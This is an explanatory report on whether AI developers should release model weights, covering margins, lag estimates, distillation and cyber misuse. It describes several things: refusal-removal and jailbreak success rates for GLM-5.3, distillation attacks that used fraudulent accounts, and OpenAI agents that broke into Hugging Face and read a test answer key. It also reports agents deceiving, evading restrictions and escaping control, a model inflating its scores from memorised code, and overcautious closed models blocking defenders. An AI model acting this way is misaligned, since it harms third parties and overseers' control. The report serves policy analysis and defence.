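One large closed developer, Anthropic, has now published enough to estimate M. It filed its accounts with the US markets regulator on 26 October 2026, before listing its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that this left about 85% of revenue, or 66% after marketing and payments to partners.

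At that rate, M is about $21.5 billion a year. If Anthropic lost 60% of it by releasing the weights, as in the invented examples, it would need to gain about $13 billion a year elsewhere to break even, before counting R. Anthropic has no chip or advertising business that could easily earn that much.

The margin helped pay for Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use, which cost at least $5.93 billion in the same six months, again by Tom's Hardware's estimate. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. That loss doesn't make M small, because Anthropic would have to pay for most of that research whether or not it released the weights.

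The same test would have given a very different result a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion and kept about 2% of it after the same costs, which puts M at under $50 million a year. Based on that year's accounts, release would have seemed to cost little, just before M grew more than four hundredfold. A developer therefore has to use the margin it expects over the life of the model and its successors, which outsiders can't work out from past accounts.

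To find s, researchers need a developer's income and costs for the same model before and after release. Moonshot has the right kind of data, because it sold both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro before publishing their weights. Its sales might have fallen anyway as curiosity wore off, so researchers would have to compare them with sales of a closed model of the same age. A better test would be for Moonshot to choose the delay at random for several models, for example between two weeks and three months. The difference in income during those months between models released earlier and later would be a fairly clean measure of how much income Moonshot loses by releasing weights.

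On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first price rise by an open developer. Its customers' response could also help estimate s. If they stayed even though other hosts kept their prices down, an open developer can keep more of its margin than the API seller in the example does. If they left, that would be evidence that s is high.

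G is harder to measure because companies rarely report it separately. Amazon could offer free credits for Ergo to a random half of a group of cloud customers and compare what the two halves later spend on everything else. Without random selection, it might attribute to Ergo spending by customers who were already expanding. To measure R, developers would need to report what they spend on legal claims and on responding to misuse for both open and closed models, since only the extra cost caused by release counts in the test. Until companies publish such figures, the evidence is fairly strong for extreme cases, such as Anthropic, and weak for a laboratory whose gains and losses are nearly equal.

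## How long secrecy protects a lead

Anthropic keeps its margin only while customers can't get an equally good model for less. Keeping Claude's weights private would protect a lot of income if rivals needed three years to match each new model, but very little if they needed three weeks. How long rivals need depends largely on what they can learn without seeing the weights.

### What developers keep secret

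| Secret | Who usually keeps it | How rivals get it or manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed developers | Theft, or training an equally good model |
| Training data | Nearly all developers, including open-weight ones | Hiring staff who know it, or collecting similar data |
| Training methods | Closed developers; open-weight developers publish some | Papers, staff moves and independent rediscovery |
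| Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer | Closed developers | Prompting the model to write out its reasoning |

Methods are the hardest to protect. Researchers talk and change jobs, and a product launch shows every competitor that an approach works. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several other labs had their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. It also reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, despite limited public information.

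A rival that learns a method still has to train a model with it. If training takes three months, a rival that learns everything on launch day will be at least three months behind.

Open-weight developers also have reasons to keep their training data and methods secret. Others can already use the current model once its weights are published, but the data and methods would help them build the next one. Moonshot, for example, could publish Kimi K3's weights and still be the only company ready to train K3.1 Pro. Publishing the data could also show copyright owners what a developer had copied, or show a competitor that the developer had trained on outputs from the competitor's model.

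Open-weight developers share their methods more freely. DeepSeek has published papers on techniques such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. These papers help its reputation, but they also help richer companies. Epoch AI points out that a company with ten times the computing power can copy a good idea as easily as a poorer company can.

### How researchers measure the lag

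Researchers usually look backwards. They take the best open-weight model and find out when the best closed model was equally good.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models using its Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient because a model that is probably slightly worse can still meet it.

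Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). If Epoch AI had required a higher score than the closed model's, K2.6 would have matched only GPT-5. Under the lenient rule, it could also count as matching Gemini 3 Pro, because the plausible ranges for their scores overlap.

Using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, Mozilla found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla found that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, in 4.4 months. So when the best closed model has a 12-hour horizon, the best open one should have a horizon of about seven hours.

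Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. It also found that open models' horizons doubled faster than closed models' did, every 3.9 months. Open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued, and that short estimate is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also had the models attack simulated networks, including one where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders.

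The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a statistical method that accounts for task difficulty to combine results from several benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and hacking separately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 result for the newer GLM-5.3, based on an index of hacking tests.

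| Measure | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available each day | Varies | 4 months, or 6 if it must score higher |
| Mozilla, METR data | Overall trend | Overall trend | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
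| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Earlier closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

These measures differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so its figure has fallen. Epoch AI's general figure, which averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, has risen slightly.

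### Why the lag may be longer in practice

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

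One likely reason is that developers tune their models towards public benchmarks. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the open–closed gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which run them badly. Poor hosting probably does not explain the PortBench result, since CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

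Memorized answers can also inflate a model's test scores. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, put flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model could not reconstruct a company's private code this way. Irregular has also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory, so the inflation affects both open and closed models.

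A model can also catch up in one field and stay far behind in another. In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. K3 was much weaker at hacking, so these results did not disprove Amodei's estimate. According to CAISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

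Epoch AI also leaves out models with too few public scores, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so their real lead may be longer than Epoch AI's measurement.

Open-weight models have become much more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right, a four-month lead protects a closed developer's income less than it did in 2025, because customers can now do more with an open model that is four months behind.

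### What a few months are worth

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns an extra margin of $200 million a month until an open-weight model matches it. The developer breaks even if the lag is five months, falls $200 million short if it is four, and comes out $200 million ahead if it is six. Whether the developer recovers the training cost in this example therefore depends on which of the measured lags applies.

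The example assumes that the extra margin starts on launch day and disappears on the day another model catches up. But sales take time to build, which reduces the total extra margin, and some customers stay out of habit or because they trust the supplier, which increases it. The example also charges the whole training cost to one model, although some of what the developer learned will help with the next.

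The lag between closed and open models also doesn't account for competition among closed developers. OpenAI may match a new Claude model before Moonshot does, and Anthropic's extra margin would then shrink early even if the open–closed lag is six months. Secrecy would still have some value, because two closed developers can both charge more than the cost of computing as long as no one offers an equally good model cheaply.

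The developer also needs to know how long its newest model will stay ahead, which nobody can measure until someone catches up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) calls this the forward-looking gap and notes that estimating it requires a forecast. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. GPT-5.4's lead had therefore lasted 3.4 months, but Anthropic could not assume that the lead of its Fable 5, which already scored 60, would last as long.

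### What distillation saves

A model that learns by trial and error may produce many bad solutions to a problem before it finds a good one. In distillation, a weaker model (the student) trains on good solutions from a stronger model (the teacher). The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts. The student's developer then needs much less computing for failed attempts and experiments.

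Epoch AI's essay estimates that distillation can cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability several times over, but calls the evidence "patchy". Its author doubts that this saving makes up for a tenfold difference in computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

DeepSeek openly distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models. This can be done with about 4 billion tokens, which is a small amount of data for model training.

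| Model | Active weights | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Distillation therefore works better for a narrow skill than for broad knowledge, and a distilled model may do well on the benchmarks its developer targeted but poorly on others.

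Distillation also doesn't give the student's developer the teacher's weights, training data or training software. According to Epoch AI's essay, a lab will probably still need its own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. Copying the teacher's answers mainly helps a lab catch up, so it needs something else to move ahead. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital likewise thinks distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a near-frontier one, but doesn't fully explain the Chinese lead in open models.

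### Anthropic's allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Lab | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless-looking versions of politically sensitive questions |
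| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs went through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic saw similar requests for data analysis arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts, though any one of them would have looked innocent. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

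The accusation is fairly specific, but all the details come from Anthropic, which competes with the three labs and wants tighter export controls. Its post doesn't include the labs' replies or any records that outsiders could check. Anthropic does say other companies saw some of the same activity on their own platforms.

The three cases also seem to differ in importance. Epoch AI's essay estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek would have obtained about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the amount needed to distill R1. A small set of well-chosen answers can still be valuable, especially for grading. But even if every allegation is true, distillation from Claude probably explains much less about DeepSeek's models than about MiniMax's.

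According to Hindustan Times, the July 2026 industry letter defends distillation as a standard way to improve and test models, and compares it to the open-source tradition of building on earlier work. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate and says frontier labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

The two sides might agree that 24,000 fake accounts go beyond the ordinary distillation that the letter defends. It is harder to judge a company that opens an account in its own name, pays the full price and trains a competing model on the answers, against the supplier's terms. Anthropic would object that a rival was getting its research for less than it cost to develop, but a start-up might think the customer was using something it had bought. The letter's distinction between ordinary distillation and unlawful extraction does not settle which of them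 is right.

### How closed developers respond

Some developers hide their models' reasoning traces, which are especially useful for training. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users of its closed reasoning models only a summary of the traces. Hiding the traces does not fully protect them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

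When developers hide reasoning traces, safety researchers can't read them to check whether a model is planning something that it leaves out of its answer. With only a summary, they have to trust the developer's account. Customers have more trouble finding where an agent went wrong, and they usually still pay for the hidden tokens.

Anthropic also uses software that looks for suspicious patterns, including requests for step-by-step reasoning. It has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used these routes to set up fake accounts. Honest students, researchers and small companies therefore face stricter checks too, although Anthropic's post gives no figures for how many of them are delayed or turned away.

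Anthropic shares technical signs of abuse with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, which makes it harder for a banned distiller to move to another supplier. But if Anthropic wrongly flags an honest customer, that customer could also have trouble with other suppliers.

A developer can prevent nearly all distillation by not selling the model to the general public, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But it then gives up most of the income that secrecy was supposed to protect.

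### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

An experiment could directly measure how much computing distillation saves. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a teacher's answers and another copy by reinforcement learning alone, then measure how much more computing the second needed to reach the same score on private tests. A university could do this with small models, but only a large lab could afford to do so near the frontier.

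Researchers could also compare how far open-weight models lag in skills that are easy to copy and in skills that are hard to copy. Closed developers block many requests for help with hacking, so distillers should find it harder to collect good examples. If distillation explains much of the catch-up, open-weight models should be further behind at hacking than at other work. Kimi K3's weak ExploitBench score fits this prediction, and The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible explanation. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which lagged less in hacking than in general ability.

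Another test would compare how long open-weight developers take to match restricted models, such as Mythos Preview, with how long they take to match models anyone can buy. A longer delay for restricted models would suggest that access to a teacher model matters. Researchers would need several such cases, because Mythos Preview was also an unusually large advance and would have been hard to match even without the restriction.

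The training data would be the most direct evidence of what Claude contributed to Moonshot's or MiniMax's models. If either company let an independent auditor see how much of its data came from Claude, and then trained a smaller version of its model without that data, the auditor could estimate Claude's contribution. Anthropic could let the same auditor check its account records, which, like the training data, are currently secret.

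## Whether misuse can be limited after release

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone can get roughly the same abilities without the closed developer's safeguards. Customers gain a cheaper supplier, but no company can switch the model off or monitor how attackers use it.

### What happens to safeguards on download

A closed developer's screening and account bans work only on its own service, so they don't apply to a model that people download and run themselves. A bank that downloads a model will probably add its own screening, but an attacker has no reason to.

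A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, along with everything else it learned, so anyone who can change the weights can weaken the refusals. The knowledge needed to write an attack is also in the weights and can survive the change. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

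Developers can avoid training models in dangerous skills, and some researchers are working on refusals that are harder to remove. A model's size also limits misuse a little. GLM-5.3 has roughly 700 billion weights, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can screen their requests. An attacker who rents chips and runs the model directly avoids that screening.

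### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners tried the model first. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai also published a comparison with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

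| What Z.ai measured | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that nobody had independently verified the results.

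Z.ai argued that open-source maintainers and small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed developers for advanced defensive tools. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. It also said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai can apply these safeguards on its own service, but it cannot check the identity of someone running a downloaded copy.

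A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The two-week delay gave the partners a chance to look for flaws in important software before everyone had the model, but it left little time to repair them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

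### What CAISI and Anthropic found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI estimated that the model was about four months behind frontier American models across its hacking benchmarks.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Anthropic ran two benchmarks, had human researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, and measured how easily an attacker could get past its refusals. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that all the tests took place in isolated environments.

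| Anthropic's benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of what an open-source program does next | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

The difference in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. Four successes in the second test is few, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had none, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

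Anthropic's 50 successes amount to 12%, far below the 54.4% that Z.ai reported on ExploitBench, probably because the two companies counted different things. CAISI divides ExploitBench into milestones on the way to a working attack, so a score that gives credit for partial progress will be much higher than a count of finished attacks. The companies also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic found that it had nearly matched a Claude model from April, while Z.ai found it well behind the newer and stronger Mythos 5 at building attacks.

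In one session with a human researcher, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model worked for a day and needed less than an hour of the researcher's attention. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Anthropic reported the new flaws to the browser's maintainers. The sessions are good evidence of what specialists can do with these models, but not of how often a beginner would succeed.

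### The cost of removing refusals

The official version of GLM-5.3 refused direct malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple ways around the refusals worked 64% to 92% of the time, and that a version of the model with its refusals largely removed complied every time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions against reading these figures as one overall failure rate for the safeguards, because they come from different test conditions. The same approaches did not work on safeguarded Claude models, although that finding comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

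Making the altered version took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400, ITmedia reports. The staff who made it had not done such work before, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives a lower cost of about $1,200.

The original model refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the altered one refused about 3%, 2% and 12% on three standard sets of them. The altered model did as well as the original in science and scored only a few per cent lower on some hacking tests. An attacker might not have to spend even $1,200, because other developers published altered versions within days of the release.

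### How far to trust Anthropic's report

Anthropic sells closed access to its models and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report. Tom's Hardware notes the planned share sale and adds that the company released two new Claude models only days after its chief executive called for slower progress. It also finds the removal of refusals unsurprising, since altered versions of open-weight models are common on Hugging Face and many of their makers want them for legitimate security testing.

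Tom's Hardware also objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. This would stop many amateurs, but a criminal group with money could rent the chips if it found a supplier and could pay without being identified.

Other testers' results support the report's main claim about ability. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks with several dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It refused none of the tasks, according to Help Net Security. Irregular had seen similar results from closed models since GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute also tested the model and found its ability to develop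 attack code was more than double its predecessor's.

Closed models remained ahead. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, though the tests were not identical. It adds that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. Z.ai had argued in August that small defenders need these tools too, which still partly answers Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

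### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence for Z.ai's argument comes from an attack a month before GLM-5.3. Over a weekend in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. They uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal computer clusters. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents reached a production database and read the answer key to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

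Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but they blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands.

Hugging Face's security team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines, so no stolen credentials or attack data left the company. The team estimated that it reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before they need it. The company also said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

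In a post about the incident, David Sacks argued against such limits, saying there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

Closed developers could reduce this problem by registering trusted defenders in advance. Removing it entirely would be hard because attackers and defenders can submit the same log or piece of code, which Anthropic acknowledges makes cybersecurity a particularly difficult area for safeguards. An unregistered company that discovers an intrusion also cannot wait for a supplier to check its credentials.

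But the defenders at Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which failed all the control-taking tasks in Anthropic's later test. They needed it to read attack logs, which does not require the ability to break into a browser. The incident is therefore a good reason to have open-weight models for defence, but a weaker reason to release the ones most capable of attack.

Private weights did not prevent the attack either. OpenAI had not sold or published the models involved, and no outsider had removed their refusals. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had suitable safeguards but was not relying on them in its own test. Keeping weights private allows a developer to monitor and stop its model, but this limits misuse only if the developer does so, including before release.

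The Straits Times reports that Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. There was no evidence that any of those agents had escaped their operators' control, as some agents at American companies had.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model's release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Critics of a release often describe what an attacker could do with the model, but judging the release also requires knowing what the attacker could already do.

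Suppose, hypothetically, that attackers cause $500 million of damage a month with the tools they have, and would cause $520 million once a new open-weight model is available. The marginal risk is $20 million a month. If a rival would publish an equally capable model four months later, the developer prevents about $80 million of damage by withholding its own, compared with $480 million if the rival would need two years. A short lag between closed and open models therefore weakens the case against any one release. Open-weight developers keep reaching frontier abilities within months, so one developer's restraint probably won't keep those abilities from attackers for long.

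The same reasoning makes testing every release more worthwhile. Ten releases that each add $20 million raise monthly damage from $500 million to $700 million, even if no single model looks very harmful. GLM-5.3 scored 4% where GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored zero, and only testing could have shown which model would make that step. When open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, tests of closed models also give early warning of what people will soon be able to download. Maintainers can then start repairing the most exposed software before the open-weight version arrives.

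An open-weight release can add a lot to what attackers can do even if it comes soon after a comparable closed model, because they may not have had access to the closed one. Kumari points out that some of the American systems in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users. A criminal who couldn't get Mythos Preview would have been using an older open-weight model, a closed model with safeguards, or human skill. Compared with those alternatives, GLM-5.3 is a bigger step than a four-month lag suggests.

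However, human researchers are a serious alternative to models like Mythos. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs. It also reports the security company Aisle's claim that its own system outperforms Mythos in several tests, though Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the alternatives matter less than this suggests, because most criminal groups are not held back by any single task. He expects them to gain from a private model that helps at many stages, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network. If he is right, tests of whether a model can build one difficult attack will miss much of the added harm, and GLM-5.2 may already have caused some of that harm.

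### Incident data

The dispute is mostly about real attacks, but most of the evidence comes from simulated ones. Counting known incidents would not settle it, because Anthropic and OpenAI can see and report attempts to misuse their APIs, while nobody monitors what a criminal does with a downloaded model. The count will therefore overstate how common misuse of closed models is relative to misuse of open ones.

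Investigators would need to record which model the attackers used, whether they had altered it, what it did for them and how much damage followed. Police could get some of this from seized servers, and incident-response companies could get some from logs. When Hugging Face published its account, it had detailed logs but still could not tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. It took OpenAI's own investigation to identify the source. Any useful dataset would have to list cases where the model is unknown separately.

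Researchers could then look at attacks of the kind that GLM-5.3 made easier, such as those that exploit newly disclosed browser flaws. The release probably caused harm if these attacks became more frequent after late August 2026, relative to attacks that need no such skill, such as password theft, and investigators kept finding altered copies of GLM-5.3 on attackers' machines. If the attacks increased but investigators mostly found stolen or jailbroken accounts for closed models, open weights would be a poor explanation for the increase. The dataset should also include flaws that defenders found and repaired with open-weight models, or it would measure only the harms of release.

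### Who pays for misuse

A developer with perfect data on the harm might still not take it into account, because R in the release condition covers only the developer's own losses. If someone uses an altered model to attack a hospital, the developer may lose nothing, while the hospital loses data and money, its patients wait longer for treatment, and its insurer may face a claim.

The hospital would have to find out which model the attacker used, show that the model made a difference, and bring a claim against a company that may be in another country. The developer can also blame whoever removed the model's refusals. R is therefore likely to be much smaller than the total harm, and it gets smaller as attacks become harder to trace to a model.

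Z.ai had a lot to gain by comparison. Business Standard reports that its annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion in July 2026 and that its market value was roughly $80 billion in August. Its shares fell by as much as 9% on the day it announced GLM-5.3 and the delay, but analysts attributed this to investors taking profits before quarterly results, and shares in its rival MiniMax fell by 16%. These figures show no clear penalty for the risk of misuse. Z.ai presumably does care about its reputation, since it accepted a two-week delay to strengthen its safeguards.

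Closed developers' models can also harm third parties. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists after OpenAI's agents attacked it. But OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, and it acknowledged the incident within days. OpenAI (2026) says that it engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Someone harmed by a downloaded model may never find anyone to hold responsible.

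The developer's calculation also leaves out benefits to other people. The invented entrant laboratory gained $20 million a year from release when R was zero. Suppose misuse of its model causes $200 million of harm and the laboratory pays $10 million of that, so it still earns $10 million from release. If other people gain $300 million from cheaper AI and better defences, everyone together is $120 million better off, but if they gain only $100 million, everyone together is $80 million worse off. The laboratory would release the weights in both cases because its profit is the same.

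## Which tools and platforms both sides share

Neither the hypothetical laboratory nor a closed competitor would have to write most of the software behind its model. Programmers have spent years building free tools for training models, running them and connecting them to other programs. Developers that disagree about publishing weights often rely on the same code, and some pay engineers to work on it together.

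| Tool or platform | What it does | Who uses it | Who mainly pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Trains models | Open and closed developers | Meta and other members of its foundation |
| vLLM, SGLang | Run models for many users | Hosting companies and some closed developers | Start-ups, Red Hat and other contributors |
| llama.cpp | Runs models on ordinary computers | Individuals and makers of desktop software | Hugging Face |
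| Hugging Face | Stores and distributes models | Nearly all open-weight developers | Its investors and business customers |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects models to tools and data | Makers of open and closed agents | Anthropic and other members of its foundation |
| Safetensors | Stores weights in a common file format | Most open-weight developers | Hugging Face and the PyTorch Foundation |
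| OpenMDW | Gives standard permission to use a model | Developers that publish models | The Linux Foundation |

### From training to download

Engineers use PyTorch to describe a model's calculations. During training, PyTorch works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error and sends the arithmetic to the chips. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard training software in 2020, the same year it kept GPT-3 closed. Ray divides large jobs among many machines. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* (2026), developers recently used Ray to build both Cursor's Composer 2.5, a closed model, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra.

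Serving engines save money by fitting more users onto each chip. While a model writes a reply, it keeps intermediate results in memory. Suppose a chip has 40 gigabytes for these results. If the software reserves 4 gigabytes per user in case the conversation gets long, the chip can serve ten users at once. If the average conversation needs only 1 gigabyte, handing out memory in small blocks as needed lets the chip serve nearly forty. vLLM became popular by managing memory this way. SGLang is especially good at reusing results when many prompts begin with the same text. llama.cpp runs compressed models on laptops, including ones without a powerful graphics chip.

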